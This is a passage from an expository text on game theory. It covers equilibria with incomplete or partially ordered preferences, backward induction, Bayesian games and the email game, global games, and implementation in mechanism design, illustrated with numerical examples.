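Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein proved a more general theorem in *Equilibrium in abstract economies without ordered preferences* (1975), which requires neither completeness nor transitivity. According to Ghosal's *Complementarity with incomplete preferences* (2010), its two main assumptions about preferences are that they have an open graph and are convex. An open graph means that a strict preference survives sufficiently small changes to the strategies involved. Convexity roughly means that a player who would rather switch to either of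 two strategies would also rather switch to any blend of them. Ghosal points out that convexity excludes indivisible choices, increasing returns to scale and people who dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Row and Column can each choose only between fast and careful, so the theorem does not apply to them unless they randomize.

Ghosal replaces convexity with complementarity, which means that higher actions by the others make a player's own higher action more attractive, or at least no less so. The first step is to treat the player as indifferent between any two outcomes they cannot rank. This makes the preferences complete and leaves the undominated choices unchanged, but the preferences are no longer transitive. Row would then be indifferent between (3, 0) and (1, 2) and between (1, 2) and (4, 1), but would still strictly prefer (4, 1) to (3, 0).

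If we count Fast as the higher action, the game of Row and Column satisfies Ghosal's conditions. Column prefers Fast when Row is fast and Careful when Row is careful, while Row cannot rank the two actions in either case, whether Column is fast or careful. The theorem guarantees a highest and a lowest pure equilibrium, which here are Fast/Fast and Careful/Careful. Completing Row's preferences can remove this guarantee. At w = 0.4, Row prefers Fast only if Column is careful, so complementarity fails and there is no pure equilibrium.

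When a player cannot rank every outcome, complementarity alone is not enough for the usual proof that an equilibrium exists, because the proof needs the player's undominated actions to have a lowest member. Suppose a player sets each of two dials to low or high, and her only preference is for both high over both low. Every setting except both low is then undominated. These three settings have no lowest member, since each of the two mixed settings is lower than the other on one dial and higher on the other dial. Ghosal therefore adds a condition called monotone closure, which requires that if one action is higher than another and the player does not rank them, either both are undominated or neither is.

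Ghosal also applies the result to players with private information who consider a range of probabilities. That proof is less secure, because it assumes that complementarity still holds after averaging over different situations. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, the higher action lowers a player's payoff by 1 if the others choose low actions and by 5 if they choose high ones. In the other, it raises her payoff by 2 either way. Ghosal's condition holds in each situation separately. On average, though, the higher action raises her payoff by 0.5 if the others choose low actions and lowers it by 1.5 if they choose high ones, so the condition fails. A stronger version of complementarity, which requires that the gain from the higher action never fall as the others choose higher actions, does hold after averaging.

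### Too many equilibria

When players cannot rank some outcomes, fewer changes of strategy lead to an outcome they strictly prefer, so games with incomplete preferences tend to have many equilibria. The reviewer of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* raises this as a drawback and adds that the usual remedy, using stricter tests to rule out some equilibria, seems less promising than one would hope.

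The example of Row and Column supports that pessimism. In an ordinary game, an equilibrium is strict if any player who switched would do worse. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues adapt this to incomplete preferences by requiring that no switch lead to an outcome at least as good as the current one. Fast/Fast and Careful/Careful both meet this requirement, although Row would not do worse by switching from either. Both also pass another common test, trembling-hand perfection, which requires a strategy to remain a good choice when the other players make mistakes with small probability. They pass because Row does not rank Fast against Careful, however likely Column is to choose each.

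One can reply that the prediction is vague only because the information is. The theory excludes two of the four pure combinations whatever Row's exchange rate is. For pure strategies, it is enough to know on which side of 1/4 and of 1/2 Row's weight lies. Shapley and Rigby similarly argue that computing the equilibria of vector games, though it may be extremely tedious, limits the range over which anyone has to compare the components. The size of the set is also usually limited. A player with K + 1 components has K free weights, so two such players typically have a set of equilibria with 2K parameters. Row has one free weight and Column has none, and their equilibria, including mixed ones, form a single path from Fast/Fast to Careful/Careful.

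This reply works best if Row has a weight that someone could discover. If it is common knowledge that Row has no such weight, only something other than Row's preferences can narrow the prediction, such as a habit of taking the safer option or the way Row settles conflicts between its aims. *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* relates Shapley's equilibrium to one in which each player is an organization whose factions bargain with each other.

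Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues propose strategic completion, a method that can find all the equilibria without convexity but does not choose among them. It involves testing one combination at a time, looking only at the outcomes that a player could reach from it by switching alone. The current outcome and any tied with it score 0, strictly preferred outcomes score +1, and all others score −1. The combination is an equilibrium exactly when no player can raise her score. Row scores 0 by staying and −1 by switching at both Fast/Fast and Careful/Careful, with outcomes scored afresh for each. Unlike Bade's completions, these scores need not fit together into one ranking of all the outcomes.

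A less mechanical version scores each alternative by its smallest gain over the current outcome in any component. From (4, 4), moving to (3, 6) loses 1 in the first component and gains 2 in the second, so it scores −1, as does moving to (6, 3). Staying scores 0, so this method finds the equilibrium that no choice of weights can find. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues apply it to two competing firms, each with owners who want profit and managers who want revenue, and again find an equilibrium that cannot be found with linear weights. They assume that the preferences are common knowledge, so each firm knows which switches its rival would consider at least as good as staying, even if it does not know the rival's scoring formula.

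### Backward induction

In a sequential game, the players move in turn and see each other's moves. The standard way to solve a finite one is backward induction, which finds the best option at each of the last choices and then works back to the start, assuming players will choose the options already found for later moves. With complete preferences, this always gives a Nash equilibrium. Le Roux shows that with partial orders it can fail to give one, even when there is only one player. His example uses abstract outcomes, but three of Row's payoffs fit it.

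```
First choice
 ├── stop ──────── (3, 0)
 └── continue ──── Second choice
                    ├── (4, 1)
                    └── (1, 2)
```

At the second choice, Row does not rank (4, 1) against (1, 2), so either is acceptable. Suppose Row would take (1, 2). The first choice is then between stopping with (3, 0) and continuing to (1, 2). Row does not rank these either, so stopping is also acceptable. Row's choice at each step is undominated, but the plan is not a Nash equilibrium, because it gives Row (3, 0) when continuing and taking (4, 1) would have been faster and safer.

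Backward induction relies on comparisons being transitive. If stopping is no worse than the planned continuation, and the planned continuation is no worse than any other, then stopping should be no worse than any of them. This holds for complete preferences, but "no worse than" is not transitive when a player cannot rank some outcomes. For example, choosing (1, 2) over (4, 1) makes sense only if the weight w is at most 1/4, and choosing (3, 0) over (1, 2) only if w is at least 1/2. No single weight supports both choices, although each is reasonable under some weight.

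Le Roux repairs the procedure by keeping both options when a player does not rank them, so a strategy leads to a set of possible outcomes. One set is better than another if every outcome in it is at least as good as every outcome in the other, and at least one outcome in it is strictly better than some outcome in the other. Le Roux proves that, in games with two options at each choice, the repaired procedure always produces an equilibrium under this comparison. He checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and expects the result to hold generally.

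In Row's case, the procedure keeps (4, 1) and (1, 2) at the second choice. At the first choice, it compares this pair with (3, 0). Because (1, 2) and (3, 0) are unranked relative to each other, the two sets are too, and the procedure keeps all three outcomes. The result is an equilibrium by Le Roux's definition, but Row can still end up with (3, 0). The procedure therefore guarantees that an equilibrium exists but does not prevent the mistake that made the procedure necessary.

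Le Roux left open whether every sequential game with partially ordered payoffs has an equilibrium in which players make definite choices. Every finite game of this kind does. Completing each player's preferences and applying ordinary backward induction gives an equilibrium of the completed game, which is also an equilibrium of the original. In the example, every completion ranks (4, 1) above (3, 0), so Row never stops with (3, 0). Row does not need to have an exchange rate, as long as Row plans the whole sequence as if using one.

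### Games without a last move

Another weakness of Nash equilibrium is that it allows empty threats in sequential games. A player may deter a move by planning a response that she would not want to carry out if another player made that move. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point that play could reach, including points the players do not expect to reach. The argument from completions applies here too, so finite sequential games with partially ordered preferences always have a subgame perfect equilibrium.

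In *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026) study games in which players move from point to point on a finite graph forever. There are finitely many payoffs, and a finite automaton can recognize which infinite plays earn which payoff. Earlier work showed that these games always have a Nash equilibrium if the preferences are strict partial orders. However, they need not have a subgame perfect equilibrium. A known example with two players and three outcomes has none, even though both players rank all three outcomes.

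In that example the players alternate, and either can stop the game on their turn. Anna likes it best if Ben stops, next best if she stops herself, and least if nobody ever stops. Ben likes it best if nobody stops, next best if he stops, and least if Anna does. Suppose Anna plans to stop on some turn. If she passed instead, someone would have to stop later, since otherwise she would gain by stopping. The next to stop could not be Anna, because Ben would gain by stopping just before her. So Ben would stop next, and since Anna prefers that to stopping herself, she would do better to wait. Anna therefore never stops. But then Ben does best by never stopping either, in which case Anna would gain by stopping.

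If Anna did not rank stopping herself against nobody stopping, "nobody ever stops" would be a subgame perfect equilibrium. Filling this gap in her preferences leaves the game with none, so gaps do not cause the lack of an equilibrium. The problem arises because a play that stops after a million turns looks the same for a very long time as one that never stops, yet leads to a quite different outcome. Le Roux and Pauly prove that subgame perfect equilibria exist when players have finitely many options at each turn and payoffs are numerical and continuous, so that plays which agree for long enough have nearly the same payoff.

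Since an equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist, Bruyère and colleagues consider how hard it is to decide whether a given game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which every player does at least as well as some specified payoff. They place no condition on the preferences, which may leave some outcomes unranked or even form cycles. They turn the question into a contest between two new players, Prover and Challenger. Prover announces payoffs and plays out a supposed equilibrium move by move. Challenger can accept each move or make the player whose turn it is deviate. After a deviation, Prover must announce new payoffs that the deviating player does not prefer to the old ones. Prover can always win this contest exactly when the equilibrium exists.

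The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so even the best method takes time exponential in the size of the game in the worst case. This is true even with two players, and it remains true if each player has only three possible payoffs. The same question about Nash equilibria is equally hard in general, but with a fixed number of payoffs per player it is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

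## When preferences are private or only nearly common knowledge

The equilibria described so far belong to games in which all players know each other's preferences, including any gaps in them. If Row's weight on speed is private instead, Column has to guess it, and Row may have to guess what Column has guessed. One player's choice depends on what she thinks the other's payoffs are, on what she thinks he thinks hers are, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of such games. Modeling each step separately would require probabilities over payoff functions, then probabilities over those probabilities, without end.

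Players may also be unsure what outcomes their actions lead to, or which strategies the others have. Harsanyi modeled all such doubts as doubts about payoffs. If others are unsure whether a player has a strategy, for example, the model gives her the strategy but allows that it might always yield her a very low payoff. Doubts about payoffs can persist even when everyone knows how a player ranks outcomes that involve no risk. Everyone may know that a rival prefers more money to less, but not how much risk he would take to get it.

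### A lottery over types

Harsanyi avoided the regress by starting the game with an imaginary lottery that draws each player's type from a joint probability distribution over types. Each player learns only her own type and then chooses. For two firms competing on price, the lottery would determine each firm's costs and finances, and how much each firm learns about the other's.

All the players know this distribution, which economists now call the common prior. They know the rules of the new game and are unsure only about the result of the lottery, so the game has complete but imperfect information and we can look for its Nash equilibria. A strategy specifies an action for every type the player might turn out to be. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type's action is best given its beliefs and the other players' strategies.

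Suppose Row's weight on speed is 0.8 with probability r and 0.2 otherwise. Both players know r, but only Row knows the weight. Row's payoffs are as follows.

| | Column: Fast | Column: Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.8, Row: Fast | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Weight 0.8, Row: Careful | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Weight 0.2, Row: Fast | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Weight 0.2, Row: Careful | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Row chooses Fast at the higher weight and Careful at the lower one, whatever Column does. Column gets 2r on average from Fast and 1 from Careful. If r = 0.7, Fast is worth 1.4, so Column chooses it. Row has the lower weight in 30 percent of cases, and the result is then Careful/Fast, which gives Column 0. Careful/Fast is not an equilibrium when Row's lack of an exchange rate is common knowledge, but it occurs in equilibrium here because Column cannot see Row's weight. If r = 0.4, Fast is worth 0.8, so Column chooses Careful.

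The prior determines Column's choice unless r is exactly one half, whereas a commonly known gap leaves two pure equilibria. This extra precision comes entirely from r, since Column could justify either action if we knew only that the weight was 0.8 or 0.2. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, explains that a description of the possible payoffs is enough for studying rationalizability, but that ordinary equilibrium analysis also needs a description of beliefs. Even a prior does not always determine what players will do, because many games have several Bayesian equilibria.

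Column's ignorance can benefit Row. At r = 0.4, a Row with weight 0.8 gets 3.4, because Column is careful. If Column knew the weight, Column would choose Fast and Row would get 2.4. This Row would rather keep the weight secret, which is a problem for any mechanism that asks players to report their preferences.

### From one prior to all possible beliefs

A prior also determines what the players believe about each other's beliefs. Suppose r = 0.4 and Column has a sensor that identifies Row's weight correctly four times out of five. The prior then covers combinations of Row's weight and the sensor's reading.

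| | Sensor reads "high" | Sensor reads "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Row's weight is 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Row's weight is 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

After reading "high", Column assigns probability 0.32/0.44, or about 73 percent, to the weight being 0.8, and chooses Fast. After reading "low", Column's probability is 0.08/0.56, or about 14 percent, and Column chooses Careful. A Row with weight 0.8 does not see the reading, but thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Column's estimate is 73 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 14 percent. Column can work this out, and every further level of belief follows from the same four numbers.

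MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* defines a common prior as a single distribution that, conditioned on any type, gives that type's beliefs. Harsanyi called games with a common prior consistent. His *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) shows that the prior in a consistent game is essentially unique. He also extended the theory to inconsistent games. In an inconsistent game, Row and Column might openly disagree about the sensor's accuracy, so that no single table could produce both players' beliefs.

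Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, returned to the infinite sequence of beliefs that Harsanyi had avoided. The first level contains a player's beliefs about the unknown payoffs, the second her beliefs about the payoffs and the others' first-level beliefs, and so on. The levels must be coherent, meaning they agree on any question they share. Mertens and Zamir showed that a coherent sequence determines a probability distribution over the payoffs and the other players' entire sequences, so the sequences can themselves serve as types. The set of all coherent sequences is the universal type space. The paper also shows that games with finitely many states can approximate any game built this way.

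Both constructions still assume common knowledge, though not of the players' preferences. Harsanyi's model assumes common knowledge of the prior. If Row doubted whether Column knew r, we would have to add types to represent the doubt, and then assume common knowledge of a prior over the larger set. The universal type space already contains those types, so it requires much less, but it still assumes that the players agree on which payoffs are possible and that all have coherent probabilities.

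A game may also have no equilibrium on such a large space. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) cites Amanda Friedenberg and Martin Meier's example of a game with finitely many actions that has no Bayesian equilibrium on the universal type space. Anyone modelling people or AI agents whose preferences are unknown therefore has to choose how many types to allow.

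### The electronic mail game

Types can also represent players who almost have common knowledge. *The electronic mail game* (Rubinstein, 2011; first published in 1989) uses them to show that such players can behave quite differently from players who have common knowledge. In the following version of the game, two players, Nora and Sam, each choose Stay or Move. The state of the world is ordinary with probability 0.75 and special with probability 0.25.

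| | Both stay | Both move | Only one moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 1 each | 0 each | Mover −2, other 0 |
| Special state | 0 each | 1 each | Mover −2, other 0 |

If the state were common knowledge, Nora and Sam could stay in the ordinary state, move in the special one, and get 1 each every time. But only Nora observes the state. If it is special, her computer emails Sam's, Sam's automatically confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when a message is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses whether to stay or move.

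Suppose Nora stays when she knows that the state is ordinary. We can then work out what both do in every other case.

1. If Sam's computer has sent nothing, either the state is ordinary (probability 0.75) or it is special and Nora's first message went astray (0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025). The first is overwhelmingly likely, so Sam stays.
2. If Nora's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message went astray (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the reply went astray (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3 percent, and in that case Sam stays. Moving would therefore earn Nora at most 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2, or about −0.51. Staying earns her 0, so she stays.
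3. If Sam's computer has sent one message, he faces the same odds that it never reached Nora. If it didn't, her computer has sent only one message and she stays. So he stays too.

The argument repeats for every number of messages. When the state is special, both players choose to stay even after a hundred confirmations, although both know that moving together would be better. They average 0.75 each, the same as they would get without email by always staying. Under a naive rule, where Nora moves whenever the state is special and Sam moves whenever he has received a message, she would average 0.9925 and he would average 0.9975. But the rule is not an equilibrium, because Nora would rather stay whenever she received no confirmation.

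The result depends on the size of the loss from moving alone. If that loss were 0.9 instead of 2, Nora would gain about 0.05 by moving after one unconfirmed message, provided Sam moved whenever he received a message. The second step would then fail, and the naive rule would be an equilibrium.

Coordination also depends on how the information travels. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) introduces a mediator who keeps the players symmetrically informed, and finds that they can coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding action if messages rarely fail. To see how this could work, suppose the mediator sends Nora and Sam one message each in the special state, with no confirmations, and neither observes the state directly. Someone who receives the message is 99 percent sure that the other did too. If the other moves on receiving a message, moving is worth 0.99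 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 and staying is worth 0. They can therefore coordinate with fewer levels of knowledge than a long exchange of confirmations would give them.

This makes more sense if we measure closeness to common knowledge differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) with one of several weaker substitutes for common knowledge, called common p-belief. Something is common p-belief when everyone thinks it has probability at least p, everyone thinks with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. When both players receive the mediator's message, it is common 0.99-belief that the state is special. The email game never comes close to common knowledge by this measure. No number of messages raises the figure above 0.4975, because whoever sends the last message thinks it more likely than not that the message failed to arrive.

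The failure to coordinate nonetheless extends beyond computers that confirm confirmations. *Faulty Communication* finds that it persists when messages are timed more realistically, and that it also occurs in larger groups who meet publicly but never all at once. The failure requires players who can follow the argument through as many steps as there are messages. If Nora and Sam expect each other to follow only ten steps, the argument stops there, and they may be able to coordinate after a longer exchange.

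### Small doubts about payoffs

In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a game with several equilibria when payoffs are common knowledge can have only one when players are slightly uncertain about the payoffs. They called games with this kind of uncertainty global games. Suppose two players each choose whether to join a project. A player who joins gets θ if the other also joins and θ − 1 if not, and a player who stays out gets 0. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, the game has two pure equilibria, one in which both join and one in which both stay out.

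Now suppose each player sees only her own slightly noisy estimate of θ, and all values of θ in a wide range are equally likely beforehand. Whatever her estimate, she thinks the other player's is equally likely to be higher or lower. A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out regardless of what the other does. If her estimate is just above 0, there is about an even chance that the other's is below 0, so joining is worth at most about −1/2 and she stays out too. Repeating this argument extends the range in which players stay out up to an estimate of 1/2. A player whose estimate is above 1 always joins, and the same reasoning extends the range in which players join down to 1/2. Players therefore join exactly when their estimate is above 1/2, however small the noise.

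Only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium whose action is better for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either action. In the special state of the email game, such a player expects 0 from staying and −0.5 from moving, so staying is risk-dominant there as well.

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that other small doubts can lead to different outcomes. Their theorem assumes a richness condition, which is that for every action of every player, some possible payoffs make that action strictly better than the player's other actions, whatever anyone else does. Then for any type and any action that is rationalizable for it, there is another type for which that action is the only rationalizable one, and whose beliefs are as close as you like to the first type's, at as many levels as you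 like. So if the special state were common knowledge, staying would be the only rationalizable action for some types extremely close to Nora's, and moving would be the only one for others just as close. Any theory that picks one of several rationalizable actions will therefore be wrong about some type that an analyst could hardly tell apart from the one in the model. Mechanisms that depend on picking one equilibrium are fragile for the same reason.

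Critics can reply that the types in the proof may be implausible. Two types can count as close because they agree at the first fifty levels of belief, even if the fifty-first involves payoffs that nobody would take seriously. If a public announcement makes the payoffs common p-belief with p near 1, players can still play any equilibrium in which each would lose by switching. An analyst who knows of such an announcement has good reason to disregard the theorem's more exotic types.

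The theorem also poses no problem for anyone who predicts only that players will choose rationalizable actions, because a sufficiently small change in beliefs can remove actions from the rationalizable set but cannot add any. So if a type has only one rationalizable action, nearby types have the same one. For example, when r = 0.7, Fast is Column's only rationalizable action, even if Column's beliefs differ slightly from the prior.

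Gaps in preferences provide a different kind of robustness. The arguments in the email game and global games pass from one player to the next through strict preferences, so a gap in Row's preferences can stop them. Both of Row's actions remain undominated under small changes to the payoffs, and therefore also if Row is slightly unsure of the payoffs, provided none of the possible payoffs is enormous. No type close enough to Row's has only one rationalizable action, so the theorem, which assumes numerical payoffs, doesn't extend to this case. Fast/Fast and Careful/Careful both survive, even if Column thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Row has a secret weight. But this robustness is easy to achieve, because the theory already allowed both equilibria.

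### Gaps and private information together

Harsanyi's lottery works equally well if some types have gaps in their preferences. Suppose Row has weight 0.8 with probability 0.4, weight 0.2 with probability 0.3, and no exchange rate with probability 0.3. The first type chooses Fast and the second Careful, while either action is undominated for the third. If the third type chooses Fast, Row chooses Fast with probability 0.7, and so does Column. If the third type chooses Careful, the probability that Row chooses Fast is only 0.4, and Column chooses Careful. Both combinations are equilibria, so the prior no longer determines Column's choice. It would if the gap were less likely, for example with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Row would then choose Fast with probability at least 0.6 whatever the third type did, so Column would choose Fast.

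Gaps can also come from a player's beliefs. Column can rank all the outcomes because its payoff is a single number, but it may have no single estimate of r. Ghosal models such players with Truman Bewley's version of the unanimity rule. Each type has a set of probability distributions over the other players' types, and prefers one action to another only if the first has a higher average payoff under every distribution in the set. In equilibrium, no type prefers another action to the one it takes. If every set contains just one distribution, this is the usual Bayesian equilibrium.

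In the earlier case where Row's weight is either 0.8 or 0.2, Column might consider every r from 0.4 to 0.7. Fast is then worth between 0.8 and 1.4, and Careful is worth 1, so Column does not rank them and both are undominated. There are again two pure equilibria, but here Row always has an exchange rate, and it is Column's ranking of actions that is incomplete. If Column considers only values from 0.6 to 0.8, Fast is worth at least 1.2, so Column prefers it at every value.

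Choosing one distribution from each type's set works much like completing a player's preferences. The result is an ordinary Bayesian game, and each of its equilibria is also an equilibrium under the unanimity rule. An equilibrium therefore always exists if there are finitely many types and actions and players can randomize. Bewley also proposed that people show inertia, keeping to their current behavior unless an alternative is unanimously better. If Column has been careful so far and considers the wider range, Column would then stay careful. Like Row's habit of taking the safer option, inertia lets us predict a choice without completing the player's preferences.

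All of these models average payoffs, which makes sense only if the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another. *Possibilistic Games with Incomplete Information* (Ben Amor, Fargier and colleagues, 2019) drops that requirement and treats utilities only as rankings. It replaces the prior with a commonly known possibility distribution, which gives fully plausible combinations of types a value of 1 and impossible ones a value of 0. To score an action, a cautious player considers each type the other player might have and takes the larger of her utility and one minus that type's possibility. The action's score is the smallest of these numbers, so a bad outcome counts in full only if it is fully plausible.

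In their example, a landlord gets a tip about whether a tenant is honest, and only honest tenants pay. Refusing to rent scores 0.5. After a favourable tip, honesty has possibility 1 and dishonesty 0.5. Renting gives the landlord a utility of 1 if the tenant is honest and 0 if not, so the numbers for honesty and dishonesty are 1 and 0.5, and renting scores 0.5. After an unfavourable tip, dishonesty has possibility 1, the utility of renting to a dishonest tenant is 0.25, and renting scores 0.25. Renting only after a favourable tip is therefore part of an equilibrium, although the landlord would do equally well by refusing after that tip too.

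These preferences have no gaps, because every action gets a score on the same scale. This requires assuming that players can compare degrees of possibility with degrees of satisfaction. Ben Amor and colleagues point out that models with complete and transitive preferences under uncertainty generally make an assumption of this kind. Mixed strategies are also unavailable, because they need ordinary probabilities, so an equilibrium may not exist. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard even for symmetric games between two players who know nothing about each other's types, so no known method is fast in every case. Moderately sized games are manageable in practice. With two players, ten actions and four types each, a standard optimization program took an average of about 0.7 seconds on versions of a game called the Traveler's Dilemma. Turning every type into a separate player and solving the resulting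 game took more than ten minutes.

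## What mechanisms can achieve under each assumption

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the players' messages or actions into outcomes. A designer chooses the rules to reach a goal, such as giving an item to whoever values it most. Economists call this goal a social choice function, which assigns an outcome to every combination of preferences the players might have. The designer doesn't know the players' actual preferences, so the rules have to rely on the players' choices. In the strict sense, a mechanism implements the goal only if, for every combination of preferences, all its equilibria lead to the outcome the function assigns.

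### Letting the players challenge each other

Suppose Clara and Diego both claim the same item. The owner values it at 10, and the other person values it at 4. Clara and Diego both know who the owner is. The mechanism's designer doesn't, but wants the owner to have the item without paying for it. In 1988 John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed that a designer can reach almost any goal in situations like this by having the players move in stages and challenge each other. A simple mechanism of this kind has two stages.

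1. Clara claims the item or gives it up. If she gives it up, Diego gets it and the game ends.
2. If Clara claims the item, Diego accepts or challenges. If he accepts, she keeps it. If he challenges, he buys it from the designer for 7, and Clara pays a fine of 1.

Each cell gives Clara's payoff, then Diego's.

| | Clara gives up | Clara claims, Diego accepts | Clara claims, Diego challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
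| Clara is the owner | 0, 4 | 10, 0 | −1, −3 |
| Diego is the owner | 0, 10 | 4, 0 | −1, 3 |

If Clara is the owner, challenging would cost Diego 3, so he would accept, and Clara claims the item. If Diego is the owner, he would gain 3 by challenging, so he would challenge a false claim. That would cost Clara 1, so she gives up. Either way the owner gets the item for free, and this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

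The mechanism relies on Clara knowing Diego's preferences. When she is the owner, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which Diego threatens to challenge any claim and Clara gives up. The threat is empty, but Clara can ignore it only because she knows the item is worth less than 7 to him.

### When the owner has a gap

Now suppose the owner cannot rank buying the item for 7 against going without it, and that this is common knowledge between Clara and Diego. If Diego is the owner and Clara makes a false claim, both accepting and challenging are undominated for him. Clara gives up if he would challenge, but claims the item and gains 4 if he would accept. Both are subgame perfect equilibria, so the mechanism no longer guarantees that the owner gets the item, even though the players still know everything about each other's preferences.

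A lower price solves the problem if the range of prices at which the owner has no ranking is narrow. If the owner would certainly pay 5, a price of 5 is low enough for the owner to challenge and still too high for a rival who values the item at 4. But if the owner has no ranking at any price from 3 to 12, no price works, because any price at which the owner would certainly challenge would also tempt the rival.

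A more elaborate mechanism would not help either, if the designer wants the item to go to whoever values it most. Suppose Clara values it at 4. The item should go to Clara if Diego values it at 3, and to Diego if he values it at 12. Each of these valuations gives a complete ranking that refines the incomplete preferences Diego has when there is a gap from 3 to 12. By the refinement theorem, every equilibrium under either complete ranking is therefore also an equilibrium under the incomplete preferences. So any mechanism that gives the item to the right person under both complete rankings has at least two equilibrium outcomes when Diego has the gap. The same argument applies to subgame perfect equilibrium, so adding stages does not help.

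### Maskin monotonicity

Eric Maskin proved that a mechanism can implement a goal in Nash equilibrium only if the goal satisfies a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose an outcome meets the goal under one set of preferences, and the preferences then change. The condition requires that the outcome still meet the goal unless someone now strictly prefers another outcome to it and did not before.

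*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) summarizes the proof. Suppose a mechanism has a Nash equilibrium that leads to the right outcome, so no player can get an outcome she strictly prefers by changing her strategy. If preferences change but the outcome does not fall in anyone's ranking, this remains true. The same strategies are therefore still an equilibrium with the same outcome, and the mechanism implements the goal only if that outcome is still right.

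The designer's goal for Clara and Diego satisfies the condition. If Diego were the owner instead of Clara, the outcome in which Clara keeps the item would fall in his ranking, because he would now rather buy it for 7. Aghion and colleagues give an example, from Oliver Hart and John Moore, of a goal that violates the condition. A buyer values an item at 14 if its quality is high and at 10 if it is low. The buyer and seller both know the quality, but a court cannot verify it. The goal is for them to trade at a price equal to the item's true value. If quality is low, the goal requires a sale at 10. If quality is high, the buyer likes that sale more, and the seller, who cares only about money, likes it just as much. The sale at 10 therefore doesn't fall in anyone's ranking, but the goal now requires a price of 14.

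A staged mechanism can still implement this goal when the quality is common knowledge. The buyer announces "high" and pays 14, or announces "low" and pays 10 unless the seller challenges. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the item for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the fine and the price, for a total of 15. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

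A buyer who knows quality is high accepts the offer, because 14 − 6 = 8 is better than an even chance of an item worth 14. If quality is low, he refuses, because 10 − 6 = 4 is worse than an even chance of an item worth 10. Challenging a false announcement therefore raises the seller's income from 10 to 15, but she loses by challenging a true one. The buyer tells the truth because lying would leave him with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 instead of 0.

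### Slight doubts about preferences

Now suppose the buyer and seller each get a signal of the item's quality. Both signals are almost always right, but the buyer's is far more reliable. If the buyer always told the truth, a seller who heard "low" would infer that his signal was low, trust it over her own and not challenge him. But then a buyer with a high signal could announce "low" and pay 10 for an item probably worth 14. So there is no equilibrium in which he always tells the truth. Aghion and colleagues also rule out equilibria in which the players randomize and approach the original strategies as the signals approach perfection.

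For other signals that are just as close to perfect, they find an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. If she challenged, the buyer would conclude that the quality was low and refuse to pay 6, so she would not benefit.

They then extend this second problem to every staged mechanism that has finitely many strategies and, under common knowledge, implements a goal that is not Maskin monotonic. Every such mechanism has a bad sequential equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubts. In a sequential equilibrium, every choice is best given consistent beliefs, even after unexpected moves. The theorem does not imply that players will choose the bad equilibrium, and experimenters have tested staged mechanisms in the laboratory.

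These doubts are small even when we measure them by common p-belief, and strict equilibria survive doubts of this size when players move simultaneously. In a staged mechanism, players also draw conclusions from each other's moves, so a doubt that was negligible at the start can become decisive.

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, replies that players usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts consistent with this. The restriction matters for Clara and Diego. The general theorem does not apply to them, because their goal satisfies Maskin monotonicity. But the equilibrium with the empty threat can still return if Diego is slightly unsure of the item's value to him, because he might take an unexpected claim by Clara as a sign that it is worth 10 to him, and challenge. If he is certain that it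 is worth 4, he never challenges, so Clara can safely claim what is hers.

### When complete preferences are private

If players don't know each other's preferences, the designer can start from the revelation principle. By this principle, if any mechanism has an equilibrium that reaches the goal, there is also a direct mechanism, in which players just report their preferences, where truthful reporting is an equilibrium that reaches the goal. The direct mechanism uses each player's reported preferences to play her original equilibrium strategy for her. Lying then has the same effect as playing the strategy for different preferences in the original mechanism, which no player gains from because the original strategies were an equilibrium.

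The designer therefore only has to check whether the goal is incentive compatible. Suppose a player's true type is t, her utility is u, and F gives the outcome for each combination of reports. The goal is incentive compatible if, given her beliefs about the others' types, the expected value of u(F(t, others), t) is at least as large as that of u(F(t′, others), t) for every false report t′. Truth-telling is then an equilibrium, but there may also be bad equilibria in which players lie.

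Yan (2025), in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, describes a company board that asks a senior and a junior analyst whether demand is high or low. The board wants to invest if both see high demand, exit if the senior analyst sees low demand, and otherwise do nothing. The analysts' signals are positively correlated, so paying them only when they agree makes telling the truth an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for both to report "high" whatever they see, or for both to report the opposite of what they see.

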